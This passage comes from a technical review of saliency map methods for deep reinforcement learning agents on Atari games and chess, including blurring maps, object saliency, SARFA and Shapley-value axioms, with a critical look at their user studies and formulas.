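In their written answers, students generally said they had switched to the control agent after seeing that the overfit agent attended mainly to "the green dots". Another question asked what visual information each agent mainly used. For the overfit agent, 67.7% of the students named the ball when they had no maps, and the same share named the hint pixels with maps. For the control agent, the share who named the ball fell from 41.9% without maps to 32.3% with them. Greydanus and colleagues attribute this drop to the maps also highlighting the paddle and the bricks.

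The same students answered before and after seeing the maps, and no comparison group watched the videos twice without them. Some students may have changed their answers because of the second viewing, or because seeing the maps made them doubt their first answer. The experimenters had also planted the cue where it had no role in the game, so someone who sees a highlight there can guess that something is wrong without understanding anything else about the agent. A real fault might involve objects that any good player would also use, and a highlight on those would be less suspicious.

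Greydanus and colleagues give no significance test, and readers cannot calculate one from the percentages, which show only a net movement of seven students. If seven students switched to the control agent and none switched away, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur by chance about 1.6% of the time. If ten switched to it and three switched away, the figure would be about 9%.

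Huber and colleagues raise the broader concern that studies of this kind may measure only how convincing the maps look. In this study, the students' answers matched how the agents had been trained, so the maps did more than look convincing. But that conclusion depends on the hint-pixel test.

### Strategies read from the maps

Greydanus and colleagues also used the maps on agents whose strategies they did not know. They trained actor-critic agents on Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout, using 40 million frames of each game, and all three agents exceeded human baselines. They then made videos of the maps for three episodes of 2,000 frames and noted what stood out.

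The Pong agent often won with a "kill shot" that the built-in opponent could not return. Greydanus and colleagues had guessed from watching it play that the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. The saliency maps highlighted the agent's own paddle as the ball approached, but not the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of actions that exploited the predictable movements of the ball and the opponent. If so, it had overfitted to that opponent and might lose to a different one.

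The hint-pixel test shows that the method can detect a cue the network takes from the current frame, but it does not support that step. The Pong conclusion depends on the ball being dark in the saliency map, which the agent's memory could also explain. An agent that tracks the ball closely could therefore produce a similar map to one that plays a fixed routine. Varying the opponent's movements or the ball's speed would help to separate these explanations.

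After the agent had played the shot, the saliency map centred on the ball. Greydanus and colleagues explain that neither paddle could now change the outcome, so the paddles' positions no longer mattered. This explanation fits the critic, which estimates whether the point will be won. It is less convincing for the actor, because if no action can change the outcome, the ball's position should not matter to the choice of action either.

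In Space Invaders, Greydanus and colleagues asked whether the agent aimed at individual aliens or just fired into dense groups. The actor's map highlighted one alien before the agent shot at it, and the critic's map then highlighted the same alien just before the reward. They interpreted this sequence as aiming. Both maps also tended to highlight the area above the agent's ship, which may help the network detect whether the ship has cover or a clear shot.

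Breakout agents often dig a tunnel through the side of the brick wall, so that the ball bounces along the top and destroys many bricks. Greydanus and colleagues expected possible tunnel locations to be bright in the saliency map from early in the game. Instead, the critic's map showed little activity at first. Twenty frames later, the far left of the wall was bright, and it stayed bright for the next 70 frames. They concluded that the agent enters and leaves a "tunneling mode" within a single frame.

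Reproducing the map has not settled what it means. xaitk-saliency's *Saliency Generation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* reruns the method on the same trained Breakout agent. The critic's map again strongly highlights holes in the wall, and the tutorial again takes this as a sign that the agent has learned to make them. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, however, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) moved the tunnel in tests of their own agent, and the bright region did not follow it.

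### Maps across training

Greydanus and colleagues also saved a copy of each network every ten million frames during training and computed saliency maps for these copies on frames from games played by fully trained agents. The untrained networks produced diffuse maps. In Breakout, the actor's map gradually concentrated on the ball and paddle, and the critic's on the upper left corner, where the tunnel would be. In Space Invaders, the maps of half-trained agents highlighted the shield in front of the ship, and the agents seemed to fire upwards without aiming. Later maps highlighted individual targets, including the valuable ship at the top of the screen. The Pong maps changed less, shifting slightly towards the ball.

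Using the same frames for every copy is a useful control because if a region becomes brighter, the cause must be in the network. But each row of images shows a single frame, so it is hard to know how general the pattern is.

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* makes this kind of comparison quantitative by adding up the saliency within each labelled object over 50 fixed frames and tracking the totals through training. Its main maps come from relevance propagation, but it repeats the key results with gradient maps and an adapted version of the blur method.

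In Breakout, saliency on the ball and paddle increased before the agents' scores did. By the end of training, the bricks received about 60% of total saliency in agents that learned Q-values and about 20% in actor-critic agents. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the agents that learned Q-values lost nearly all their reward, while the actor-critic agents played about as well as before. Changing the score display and the wall colour had no measurable effect on any of the agents. These experiments tested whether the saliency maps predicted the agents' behaviour, which the 2018 interpretations of strategy did not do.

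### Agents that play badly

The maps may be more useful when an agent fails, because they can suggest where to look for the fault. Greydanus and colleagues examined their agents for three games in which training never brought performance up to human baselines.

In Ms. Pac-Man, the player eats dots along the corridors of a maze while avoiding ghosts. The maps of several partly trained agents highlighted corridors, but not the ghosts or Ms. Pac-Man. Corridors look different once the dots are gone, so the agents may have used the corridors to work out their own position. This prompted Greydanus and colleagues to check the rewards, and they found that an agent received zero when a ghost caught it. They suggested that, with such sparse rewards, the agent could not learn that ghosts are dangerous.

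Anyone can verify that the game has no penalty for being caught, but it is less certain that the missing penalty caused the failure. An agent that is caught loses the chance to eat more dots, so its return does contain some information about the danger. Training another agent with a penalty for being caught would test the explanation.

In Frostbite, the player leaps between floating platforms. The saliency map highlighted the goal at the top of the screen, although the agent should have been using the platform it was about to land on. In Enduro, the map highlighted distant mountains and missed a car that the agent needed to avoid. Greydanus and colleagues thought that both agents were fixated on distracting objects, and that these flaws would be difficult or impossible to find without saliency maps. They did not alter the mountains or the goal to see whether the agents played differently.

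### A first test of memory

Blurring the current frame cannot measure how much an agent depends on its memory, so Greydanus and colleagues ran a preliminary test on the LSTM layer. They reduced all entries of the memory vector by 1%, since it has no spatial layout to blur, and measured how much the policy changed. This gives one score per frame for the whole memory but does not identify which earlier event mattered.

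In Pong and Breakout, the score peaked immediately before the ball reached the paddle. The result for Space Invaders was less clear. The peak might mean that the network uses its memory to judge the ball's path at that moment. But Greydanus and colleagues acknowledge that the policy might then be most sensitive to any disturbance, whether in the memory or in the image. Comparing the two kinds of disturbance frame by frame would help to show whether memory plays a special role.

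## Masking objects and scoring a single action: Iyer and colleagues, and SARFA

The blurred discs used by Greydanus and colleagues rarely match the objects in a game, and their score for the actor sums the changes across all actions, including those the agent did not choose. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) instead remove whole objects and measure only the Q-value of the chosen action. SARFA, a later method by Puri and colleagues, also focuses on the chosen action but measures how it compares with the alternatives.

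### Removing one object at a time

Iyer and colleagues find the objects by template matching. The program has a small picture of each kind of object, such as a ghost or a cherry in Ms. Pac-Man. It slides this picture across the screen and records the places that closely resemble it. It then paints over one object $o$ in the background colour, which turns the state $s$ into an altered state $s_o$, and runs the network on both. The object's score is the fall in the Q-value of the chosen action $a$:

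$$w_o = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a)$$

Suppose the agent moves right with a Q-value of 5. If hiding a pellet lowers this to 4.6, the pellet scores 0.4. If hiding a ghost raises it to 7, the ghost scores −2. Iyer and colleagues call objects with positive scores "good" and those with negative scores "bad", and distinguish them by shading. The blurring method would lose this distinction because its scores are squared.

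The method also takes little computation. Iyer and colleagues count $2k$ passes through the network for $k$ objects, but $k+1$ would be enough, because the original frame gives the same Q-value each time. A screen with ten objects therefore needs 11 passes, compared with 257 for the blurring method.

Painting over an object in Ms. Pac-Man often produces a realistic screen. A frame with one pellet missing looks like a frame after the player has eaten that pellet, so the pellet's score has a clear meaning. But these agents receive the last four frames, and an object removed only from the newest one is still visible in the other three. Iyer and colleagues also trained agents with extra input channels that mark the position of each kind of object. For those agents, hiding an object also requires clearing its channel.

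Anything without a template gets no score, so the maps leave out the walls of the maze. *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a companion paper by the same group, finds the object maps clearer and more meaningful than gradient maps. This is a judgement by eye of how readable the maps are, and maps that score whole objects tend to look tidier than maps that score individual pixels.

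### Predicting Pac-Man's next move

Iyer and colleagues tested the maps on 40 participants from the University of Pittsburgh. In the first task, participants watched a five-second clip of the agent playing Ms. Pac-Man, then saw three frames of object saliency maps and judged whether they came from the same clip. The mismatched maps came from clips in which Pac-Man was in the same area but moved differently. Participants were right 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and their accuracy rose from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second.

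The second task was to predict the agent's next move. Half the participants saw the last three screenshots before the move, and the other half saw the object maps for the same frames. The map group was right 58.0% of the time and the screenshot group 56.5%, not a significant difference. Iyer and colleagues point out that the map group could not see the walls or identify the objects, so the maps must have provided something that made up for this. Showing a third group both the maps and the screenshots would have tested whether the two together work better than either alone.

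The results varied a lot between the ten scenarios. In one, Pac-Man could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some pellets. Of those who saw screenshots, 75% expected it to go for the cherry, while 60% of those who saw the maps correctly predicted that it would go down. A map is most useful in cases like this, where the agent does not do what a person would. However, the maps led to significantly better predictions in only two scenarios, and to significantly worse ones in another. A strict correction for ten comparisons would require a p-value below 0.005, and the smallest p-value among these three scenarios was 0.007.

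### The bishop, the queen and the pawn

Object saliency measures a Q-value, so it cannot distinguish a worse action from a worse position. Puri and colleagues show this with a chess position in which White is to move. The chess engine Stockfish plays Bb6, moving a bishop to b6, where it attacks Black's rook on a5 and queen on c7. A white knight on a4 protects the bishop.

White's queen on d1 has no part in this tactic, but removing it lowers the Q-value of every move. Object saliency and the blurring method's score for the critic therefore both mark it as important.

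The black pawn on c6 causes a different problem. Removing it makes another bishop move, Bb4, more attractive but doesn't change the Q-value of Bb6, so object saliency would give the pawn a score of zero. The blurring method's score for the actor counts changes to every action, so Puri and colleagues find the pawn highlighted in that method's map.

They want a map to leave out both pieces, and they name two properties that would achieve this. Specificity means a feature scores highly only if removing it makes the chosen action worse relative to the others, which excludes the queen. Relevance means a feature scores low if removing it mainly changes how the other actions compare with each other, which is meant to exclude the pawn. SARFA stands for "specific and relevant feature attribution".

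The argument that the pawn is irrelevant is weaker than the same argument about the queen. On their project page, *Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution (SARFA)*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2020) explain that removing the pawn lowers the relative value of Bb6 only because Bb4 improves. Whether that makes the pawn irrelevant depends on what the map is meant to explain. The pawn is not part of the trap that makes Bb6 strong, but it helps explain why Stockfish prefers Bb6 to Bb4, because without the pawn the choice would be closer or might even go the other way.

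### How SARFA calculates a score

SARFA needs the Q-values of all actions in the original state $s$ and in the state $s'$ with one feature removed. In chess, removing a piece can make some moves illegal and others legal, so Puri and colleagues compare only the moves that are legal in both positions. Write $\hat a$ for the chosen action, the one with the highest Q-value in $s$. The method first applies a softmax to the Q-values:

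$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}}$$

This looks like the probability of an action, but an agent that always plays the best action does not use it to choose. It measures how good the chosen action is relative to the others, and it depends on the scale of the rewards. Specificity is the fall in this number:

$$\Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$$

If every Q-value falls by the same amount, $\Delta p$ is zero.

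For relevance, the method leaves out the chosen action and applies a softmax to the rest:

$$P_{\text{rem}}(s,a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{b\neq\hat a} e^{Q(s,b)}} \qquad \text{for } a \neq \hat a$$

It then compares this distribution before and after the removal, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{KL} = \sum_{a\neq\hat a} P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)}{P_{\text{rem}}(s,a)}$$

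The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same, and it has no upper limit. Puri and colleagues turn it into a similarity between 0 and 1:

$$K = \frac{1}{1+D_{KL}}$$

The final score is the harmonic mean of the two quantities:

$$S[f] = \frac{2K\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

A harmonic mean is low if either number is low, so the white queen, with $\Delta p = 0$ and $K = 1$, gets a score of zero. An ordinary average would not work here because it would give the queen 0.5.

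Suppose three actions have Q-values of 2, 1 and 0, and removing a feature changes these to 1, 1 and 0. The softmax value of the chosen action falls from 0.665 to 0.422, so $\Delta p$ is 0.243. The other two Q-values do not change, so $D_{KL}$ is 0 and $K$ is 1. The score is $2 \times 0.243 / 1.243$, or about 0.39.

In an appendix, Huber and colleagues describe SARFA with $K$ equal to the KL divergence itself. That definition would give a score of zero in the example above, where the feature affects only the chosen action. This is probably a mistake in the description, since SARFA did well in their benchmark at identifying what matters to the choice of action.

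### How much the relevance term does

The next table uses invented numbers to compare three removals that start from the same Q-values of 2, 1 and 0. The blurring method's scores are calculated by treating the Q-values as logits.

| Effect of the removed feature | Q-values after removal | Object saliency | Blurring score | $\Delta p$ | $K$ | SARFA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supports only the chosen action (like the knight) | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.243 | 1 | 0.39 |
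| Supports all actions equally (like the queen) | 1, 0, −1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Holds back another action (like the pawn) | 2, 3, 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.406 | 0.855 | 0.55 |

Object saliency does not distinguish the knight from the queen, and the blurring score ranks the knight last. SARFA scores the queen as intended, but it scores the pawn above the knight, even though its relevance term is meant to remove features like the pawn.

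This happens because an improvement in one alternative also lowers the relative standing of the chosen action. $\Delta p$ rises to 0.406, while $K$ falls only slightly. $K$ can fall further in chess, where there are usually many more legal moves. If 29 other moves were equally attractive before the removal and one of them then took all the probability among them, $D_{KL}$ would be about 3.4 and $K$ about 0.23. A $\Delta p$ of 0.406 would then give a score of 0.29. Puri and colleagues' map for the Bb6 position does leave the pawn out, but the formula does not ensure this in general.

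The relevance term also has very little effect on features with a small $\Delta p$. If $\Delta p$ is 0.05, halving $K$ from 1 to 0.5 lowers the score only from 0.095 to 0.091. Most of SARFA's difference from object saliency therefore comes from the softmax, which cancels changes that all actions share. This fits with Huber and colleagues' observation that the other methods they tested on Atari agents regularly highlighted the score display, a good sign of how well the game is going, but none of the SARFA maps they looked at did.

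### Removals that favour the chosen action

Puri and colleagues state that every score lies between 0 and 1, which is true when $\Delta p$ is positive. But when removing a feature makes the chosen action more attractive, $\Delta p$ is negative and the formula no longer behaves like a mean. This can happen, for example, when the removed feature is an enemy piece that guards the move's destination square.

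If $\Delta p = -0.5$ and $K = 1$, the score is $-1/0.5 = -2$. As $\Delta p$ falls towards $-K$, the denominator approaches zero and the score falls without limit. Once $\Delta p$ is below $-K$, the score becomes positive. With $\Delta p = -0.5$ and $K = 0.4$, it is +4, so a feature that counted heavily against the action would appear to support it more strongly than any feature that truly did.

The sizes of positive and negative scores aren't comparable either. If the first action is the chosen one, changing the Q-values from 2, 1, 0 to 1, 1, 0 gives a score of 0.39, while the reverse change gives −0.64.

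The paper does not discuss negative values of $\Delta p$. Setting the scores to zero in these cases would restore the stated range, but the map would then show only the features that support an action. Someone investigating a dangerous decision would not see which features counted against it. Keeping $\Delta p$ itself for these features would preserve that information.

The formula is also undefined for the piece that makes the move. Without the bishop, Bb6 is illegal, so $Q(s',\hat a)$ does not exist. In one published example, the best move is a queen sacrifice and the map highlights the queen, so the implementation must handle this case by some separate rule.

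### Maps for particular moves

SARFA explains one action at a time, so it can produce a different map for each move in the same position. Puri and colleagues show maps for the three best moves in one chess position. The map for a queen move to d4 highlights a pawn on g7, which the queen protects from there. The maps for the other two moves do not highlight the pawn, a difference that a single map for the whole policy could not show.

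In the position with the queen sacrifice, White's queen captures a pawn on h7. Black's king has to take the queen, and a white rook then gives checkmate on h5, because a white bishop guards the escape square g6. The map highlights the queen, the rook and the bishop, which are the pieces a chess teacher would point to. The scores for the rook and the bishop come from removing each piece and running Stockfish again.

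Puri and colleagues also present maps for Go and three Atari games. In the Go example, the MiniGo agent places a black stone to begin capturing a group of four white stones. The blurring method's formula highlights almost every stone on the board, while SARFA highlights the four white stones and the black stones around them. On Atari frames, SARFA's highlights cover smaller areas than those of Greydanus and colleagues. Smaller highlights are easier to read, but the comparison does not show that the unhighlighted regions had no influence.

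The Atari agents are the actor-critic agents of Greydanus and colleagues, which have no Q-values. The logits are the natural substitute, and the first softmax then gives the agent's actual action probabilities. This makes SARFA easier to interpret directly, because $\Delta p$ is the change in how often the agent would choose the action.

Most of the chess evidence comes from Stockfish 10, which searches through possible continuations and rates positions with a heuristic measure instead of a neural network. According to the project page, the original motivation was to understand AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by reinforcement learning. Puri and colleagues chose Stockfish partly to show that their method works on any agent that provides Q-values. They also show maps for LeelaZero, a deep reinforcement learning agent, but their numerical comparisons use Stockfish.

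### Solving puzzles with and without maps

Puri and colleagues asked 40 chess players with Elo ratings between 1600 and 2000, the level of a good club player, to find the best move in 15 puzzles. Each puzzle came either without a saliency map or with a map from one of three methods.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
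| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

Players who saw SARFA's maps solved more puzzles, and faster. Those who saw the maps of Greydanus and colleagues did worse than those who saw no map. Puri and colleagues attribute this to highlights on pieces irrelevant to the tactic.

The paper contradicts itself about the maps of Iyer and colleagues. The text describes them as "marginally better" than no map because they highlight few pieces, but in the table, players with these maps solved less than half as many puzzles as players without any and took about 25 seconds longer. The introduction is also inconsistent with the table. It credits SARFA with nearly 25% better accuracy and 31% less time than existing approaches, whereas the table shows an advantage of 32 percentage points in accuracy and 6% in time over the maps of Greydanus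 and colleagues, and 48 points and 34% over those of Iyer and colleagues.

The comparison with the no-map condition does not depend on these disputed figures. Puri and colleagues report no significance test. If the 600 attempts were independent and split evenly between the four conditions, the gain of 16 percentage points would be nearly three standard errors. Each player solved several puzzles, so the attempts were not fully independent and the evidence is somewhat weaker than this, but it is still reasonable to believe that the maps helped.

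SARFA's maps helped players find the best move, but a map can do that by acting as a hint. Each puzzle has one correct move, and highlighting the pieces in the tactic narrows the search. A grandmaster could draw even better hints by hand without knowing anything about Stockfish, so helping players doesn't show that a map explains the agent accurately. The study also can't establish that the other maps were wrong about the agent. Stockfish's Q-values do depend on the white queen, so a map that highlights it may confuse a player and still be correct about what those Q-values depend on.

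### Agreement with chess experts

Puri and colleagues collected 100 chess puzzles, each with a single correct move, for a comparison without test subjects. Three experts rated above 2200 marked the pieces important for playing that move, and a majority vote decided which pieces counted. The project's data page, *Chess Saliency Dataset* (2020), describes the marks as a record of what experts "actually pay attention to".

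Each saliency method scores every piece and highlights those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold highlights more of the pieces the experts marked, but also more of those they did not mark. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the fraction of marked pieces highlighted against the fraction of unmarked pieces highlighted as the threshold varies. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen marked piece scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, so random scores would give 0.5 and perfect agreement 1. SARFA reached an AUC of 0.92, higher than both earlier methods.

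Puri and colleagues used the same puzzles to test the parts of the formula. The harmonic mean of $\Delta p$ and $K$ agreed with the experts better than either term alone, and better than their average, geometric mean or minimum. Including the relevance term therefore improves agreement on these positions, despite its weakness in the three-action example. But if Puri and colleagues used these results to choose the harmonic mean, the same 100 puzzles are not an independent test of that choice.

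They also removed one unimportant piece at random from each position and calculated the AUC again. It stayed at 0.92, whether the piece was unimportant according to the experts or according to SARFA. The agreement with the experts is therefore stable on average, but individual maps may still have changed, because gains in some positions can cancel losses in others.

Huber and colleagues object that the dataset measures whether the maps match human reasoning, not whether they reflect the agent's. For example, an expert on Breakout would mark the ball and the paddle, but the overfit hint-pixel agents of Greydanus and colleagues had learned to copy a signal at the top of the screen. A faithful map of such an agent would highlight that signal, and would therefore agree less with experts than a map that always highlighted the ball regardless of the agent.

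A simple rule could match chess experts' judgments just as easily without using an agent, by highlighting every enemy piece that the moved piece attacks and every friendly piece that guards its new square. For Bb6, this rule highlights at least the black rook, the black queen and the white knight, the same three pieces that Puri and colleagues single out in SARFA's map. The rule uses only the move and the board, so its success is not evidence of how Stockfish found the move.

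Agreement is still some evidence when the agent is very strong and the position has one clear solution. Stockfish finds the move by calculating the tactic, so removing a piece that the tactic needs should lower the move's Q-value, and a map that missed all those pieces would be suspicious. Agreement is weaker evidence for worse agents, because a weak or overfitted agent may choose a move based on something else. Those are also the agents that people most need to understand.

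### Empty squares, kings and pairs of pieces

Puri and colleagues list several limits of removing pieces. An empty square can be essential to a move, for example when a rook needs an open line, but it has no piece to remove. Adding a piece to the square would test its importance, but they leave this for future work. The method also cannot remove a king, because the resulting position would be illegal, so the king gets no score even in an attack aimed at it.

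Removing one piece at a time also misses pieces that can stand in for each other. If the knight and a second white piece both guarded b6, removing either one would leave the bishop protected. Both could then score close to zero, although Bb6 would fail if both were removed. The two facts on the road sign in the example by Beechey and colleagues present the same difficulty.

Later work on chess addresses some of these problems. Fritz and Fürnkranz (2021) proposed refinements in *Some Chess-Specific Improvements for Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps*. A thesis, *Explaining a chess agents moves using local interpretable model agnostic explanations*, adapts LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the agent's outputs on many altered versions of one input. The adapted method moves pieces to other squares as well as removing them, so it can score the king. On 102 puzzles, it performed about as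 well as existing techniques.

*PVCFA* follows the principal variation, the sequence of best moves that an engine expects from both players, and measures the effect of the pieces along the whole line. Its abstract reports that the method is faster than SARFA and that its maps carry more information because they also show how pieces are involved in later moves. This is useful for explaining a move such as a sacrifice whose benefit comes three moves later. But showing more pieces is an improvement only if the agent's choice depended on them, and following a longer line can highlight more pieces that matter to the game but not to the present decision.

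*Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* addresses the problem of pieces that can replace each other by removing pieces in combinations. The method still cannot score the king, and it requires far more computation than SARFA. A position with 20 pieces besides the kings has $2^{20}$ combinations, or about a million, while SARFA would need only 21 evaluations. The method also explains how good a position is rather than why the engine prefers one move, a distinction SARFA introduced the softmax to make.

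## What a theoretical guarantee is, and which ones these methods lack

Beechey and colleagues object that gradient maps, the blurring method and SARFA lack theoretical guarantees, but researchers use the word "guarantee" for at least three things. To tell them apart, suppose a driving agent brakes if it sees a red traffic light or the brake lights of the car ahead. Its output is 1 when it brakes and 0 when it doesn't. In the current state it sees both, so it brakes.

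Some guarantees are axioms, which are rules about how a method divides the credit. One axiom requires the scores to add up to the total effect, so here the scores for the red light and the brake lights would have to add up to 1. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists 17 such axioms. A proof that a method satisfies an axiom applies to every agent and every state.

Other guarantees limit the error. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an attribution faithful if its scores predict the effects of a stated family of interventions to within a stated tolerance. For the driving agent, such a guarantee might be that the scores predict the output to within 0.1, whichever lights someone covers. The definition also requires the model to have trained on inputs altered by the stated interventions. Ordinary Atari agents don't meet this condition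 for blurring, because they train only on real frames.

A proof of sufficiency shows that certain features determine the action whatever the other features are, without assigning scores. For the driving agent, the red light alone is sufficient for braking. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) develops such proofs for networks whose decisions affect their later inputs, as an agent's do.

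### Five axioms

The axioms for Shapley values refer to a characteristic function $u(C)$, which gives the agent's output when it observes only the features in the set $C$. For a given characteristic function, Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy the first four axioms below.

| Axiom | Requirement | Driving example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Efficiency | The scores add up to $u(\text{all}) - u(\text{none})$. | The agent brakes with probability 0.9 if it knows everything and 0.2 if it knows nothing, so the scores add up to 0.7. |
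| Linearity | A weighted mix of two agents gets the same weighted mix of their scores. | A car obeys agent A half the time and agent B half the time, so each feature gets the average of its two scores. |
| Symmetry | Two features with the same effect in every combination get equal scores. | The red light and the brake lights are interchangeable reasons to brake, so they score the same. |
| Nullity | A feature with no effect in any combination scores zero. | A billboard never changes the braking, so it scores zero. |
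| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores. | Two networks brake identically for every possible camera image, so they get the same map. |

Sundararajan and colleagues introduced implementation invariance. They argue that a network often has more weights than it needs, so different sets of weights can compute the same function. Where training starts may determine which set it reaches, and that should not change the explanation.

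Nullity does not follow from the other three Shapley axioms, although Beechey and colleagues say it does. Splitting the total equally among all features satisfies efficiency, linearity and symmetry, but it gives the billboard as much credit as the red light. Scores can therefore add up correctly without showing which features matter.

Two methods can also satisfy very similar axioms and still disagree. In a driving version of an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, an agent drives at the legal limit or the speed traffic allows, whichever is lower. The limit is 30 km/h and traffic allows 90 km/h. With a baseline of zero for both speeds, integrated gradients attributes all 30 km/h to the limit, while the Shapley value attributes 15 km/h to each. Both sets of scores add up to 30. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective.

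They also presented integrated gradients as the only method of its class to satisfy certain axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to these uniqueness claims, and proves four replacements, each of which holds only within a stated class of methods. Any claim that only integrated gradients satisfies a set of axioms therefore needs to be checked against the class of methods it covers.

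### Features that can replace each other

The two lights pose the same problem as the arrow and the distance on the road sign. Covering either light alone changes nothing, so a method that removes one feature at a time gives each a score of zero, but efficiency requires the scores to add up to 1.

Now suppose the agent brakes only when it sees both. Removing either one lowers the output from 1 to 0, so if the score is the drop in output, each gets a score of 1. The scores add up to 2, even though removing both lowers the output by only 1.

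Sarpong and Commey explain that hiding one part of the input measures a single marginal contribution, the effect of adding that part when all the others are present. The blurring method and SARFA start from the same comparison, so they also give zero to both lights when the agent brakes for either one. Gradients can fail in the same way. Let $r$ be 1 when the red light is visible, and $b$ be 1 when the brake lights are visible. Then $r + b - rb$ describes an agent that brakes for either, and $rb$ describes one that needs both. At $r = b = 1$, the derivatives with respect to $r$ and $b$ are both 0 for the first formula and both 1 for the second.

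The double counting does little harm if the reader only wants to know which features matter. The pair of zeros is worse, because someone checking whether the agent responds to red lights would conclude that it does not.

Testing combinations of features can keep interchangeable features on the map, even when a method violates efficiency. The Banzhaf value, which Covert and colleagues describe, averages a feature's effect over all subsets of the other features. It gives each light 0.5 in the first case. If a stop sign becomes a third interchangeable reason to brake, each of the three gets 0.25. The total is 0.75, which violates efficiency, but every relevant feature still appears on the map. Covert and colleagues write that the preference between efficiency and the Banzhaf value's alternative axiom may depend on the use.

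### Agents that act alike but get different maps

Suppose the driving agent instead chooses between braking, coasting and accelerating, with logits of 2, 1 and 0. Blurring a billboard raises each logit by 1, which leaves the action probabilities unchanged. The blurring method still gives the billboard a score of 1.5, half the sum of the squared changes in the logits. This is higher than the score of 0.4 in the earlier Pong example, where the blur did change the probabilities.

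A second agent might have logits of 2, 1 and 0 whether or not the billboard is blurred. If the two agents' logits differ in each state only by the same amount added to all three, both agents choose every action with the same probability. But the billboard's saliency score is 1.5 for the first agent and zero for the second.

Whether this violates implementation invariance depends on whether the output is taken to be the logits or the action probabilities. The two networks produce different logits, so maps of the logits can differ without violating it. Those maps will still mislead a reader who wants an explanation of the driving. The usual training objectives for an actor depend on the logits only through the probabilities, so training does not directly prevent shifts that add the same amount to every logit. How often such shifts distort real maps is an empirical question.

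A simple fix is to subtract the average logit before comparing. In this example, that leaves no change, so the score is zero. Comparing probabilities would also work, but it would lose the sharpness for which Greydanus and colleagues chose logits.

The gradient maps of Wang and colleagues may have a similar weakness. Their dueling network subtracts the average from its advantage stream's outputs before computing Q-values, so adding the same state-dependent amount to all of those outputs leaves every Q-value unchanged. If the maps use the gradient of the outputs before this subtraction, two networks with identical Q-values can have different advantage maps.

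Shapley values for logits would have the same fault as the blurring method. Beechey and colleagues avoid it by dividing up action probabilities when they explain behaviour. Their earlier paper, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023), gives an example of an output that poorly matches the question. In a small grid where the best action is always to go north, no coordinate affects what the agent does. Shapley values for the Q-value of "north" still give the vertical coordinate a score of −0.5 in one of the squares, because the squares differ in expected return. The axioms hold for the division of the Q-value, but that division doesn't explain the agent's behaviour.

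### Rewards in a different unit

Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies every true Q-value by 10, so an agent that always plays the action with the highest Q-value would behave exactly as before. SARFA's saliency scores can still change, because SARFA applies a softmax to the Q-values and the result depends on their scale.

Take Q-values of 2, 1 and 0 for braking, coasting and accelerating. Suppose that removing the red light changes these to 1, 1 and 0, and that removing the brake lights changes them to 0.8, 0 and 1. Multiplying all of these numbers by the same constant gives the following scores:

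| Reward scale | Drop in Q-value, red light | Drop in Q-value, brake lights | SARFA, red light | SARFA, brake lights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 10 | 12 | 0.67 | 0.16 |

The drop in Q-value grows in proportion to the rewards, so the brake lights always score 20% more than the red light. SARFA's scores are not proportional to the rewards, and the order of the two features reverses at a reward scale of 10.

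The reversal comes from the relevance term $K$. Removing the brake lights swaps the order of coasting and accelerating. At a scale of 1, this changes the softmax weights moderately, and $K$ is 0.68. At a scale of 10, the softmax puts nearly all the weight on one of the two actions, so the same swap moves nearly all of it to the other, and $K$ falls to 0.09.

The SARFA formula by Puri and colleagues has no temperature, a constant that would divide the Q-values before the softmax to set their scale. Chess engines commonly report evaluations in hundredths of a pawn, and using that unit instead of pawns (150 instead of 1.5) multiplies every Q-value by 100. Readers therefore need to know which unit was used to reproduce a published SARFA map.

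The problem doesn't arise in the same way for actor-critic agents, where SARFA uses logits. Multiplying the logits by 10 changes the action probabilities, so the scores should change too. Adding a constant to all the logits has no effect on SARFA, because the constant cancels in both of its softmaxes. For these agents, SARFA's scores depend only on the action probabilities, which is an advantage over the blurring method.

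### The methods compared

The table compares the methods as published, with Shapley values for action probabilities in the last row. Implementation invariance is defined with respect to the output that each method measures. The last column shows whether two agents that always act alike get the same scores, which is a stricter test.

| Method | Efficiency | Linearity | Symmetry | Nullity | Implementation invariance | Same scores for agents that act alike |
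| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient maps | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Blurring | No | No | Yes, for regions | Yes, for regions | Yes | No |
| Drop in Q-value | No | Yes, for a fixed action | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| SARFA | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only with logits |
| Shapley values | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

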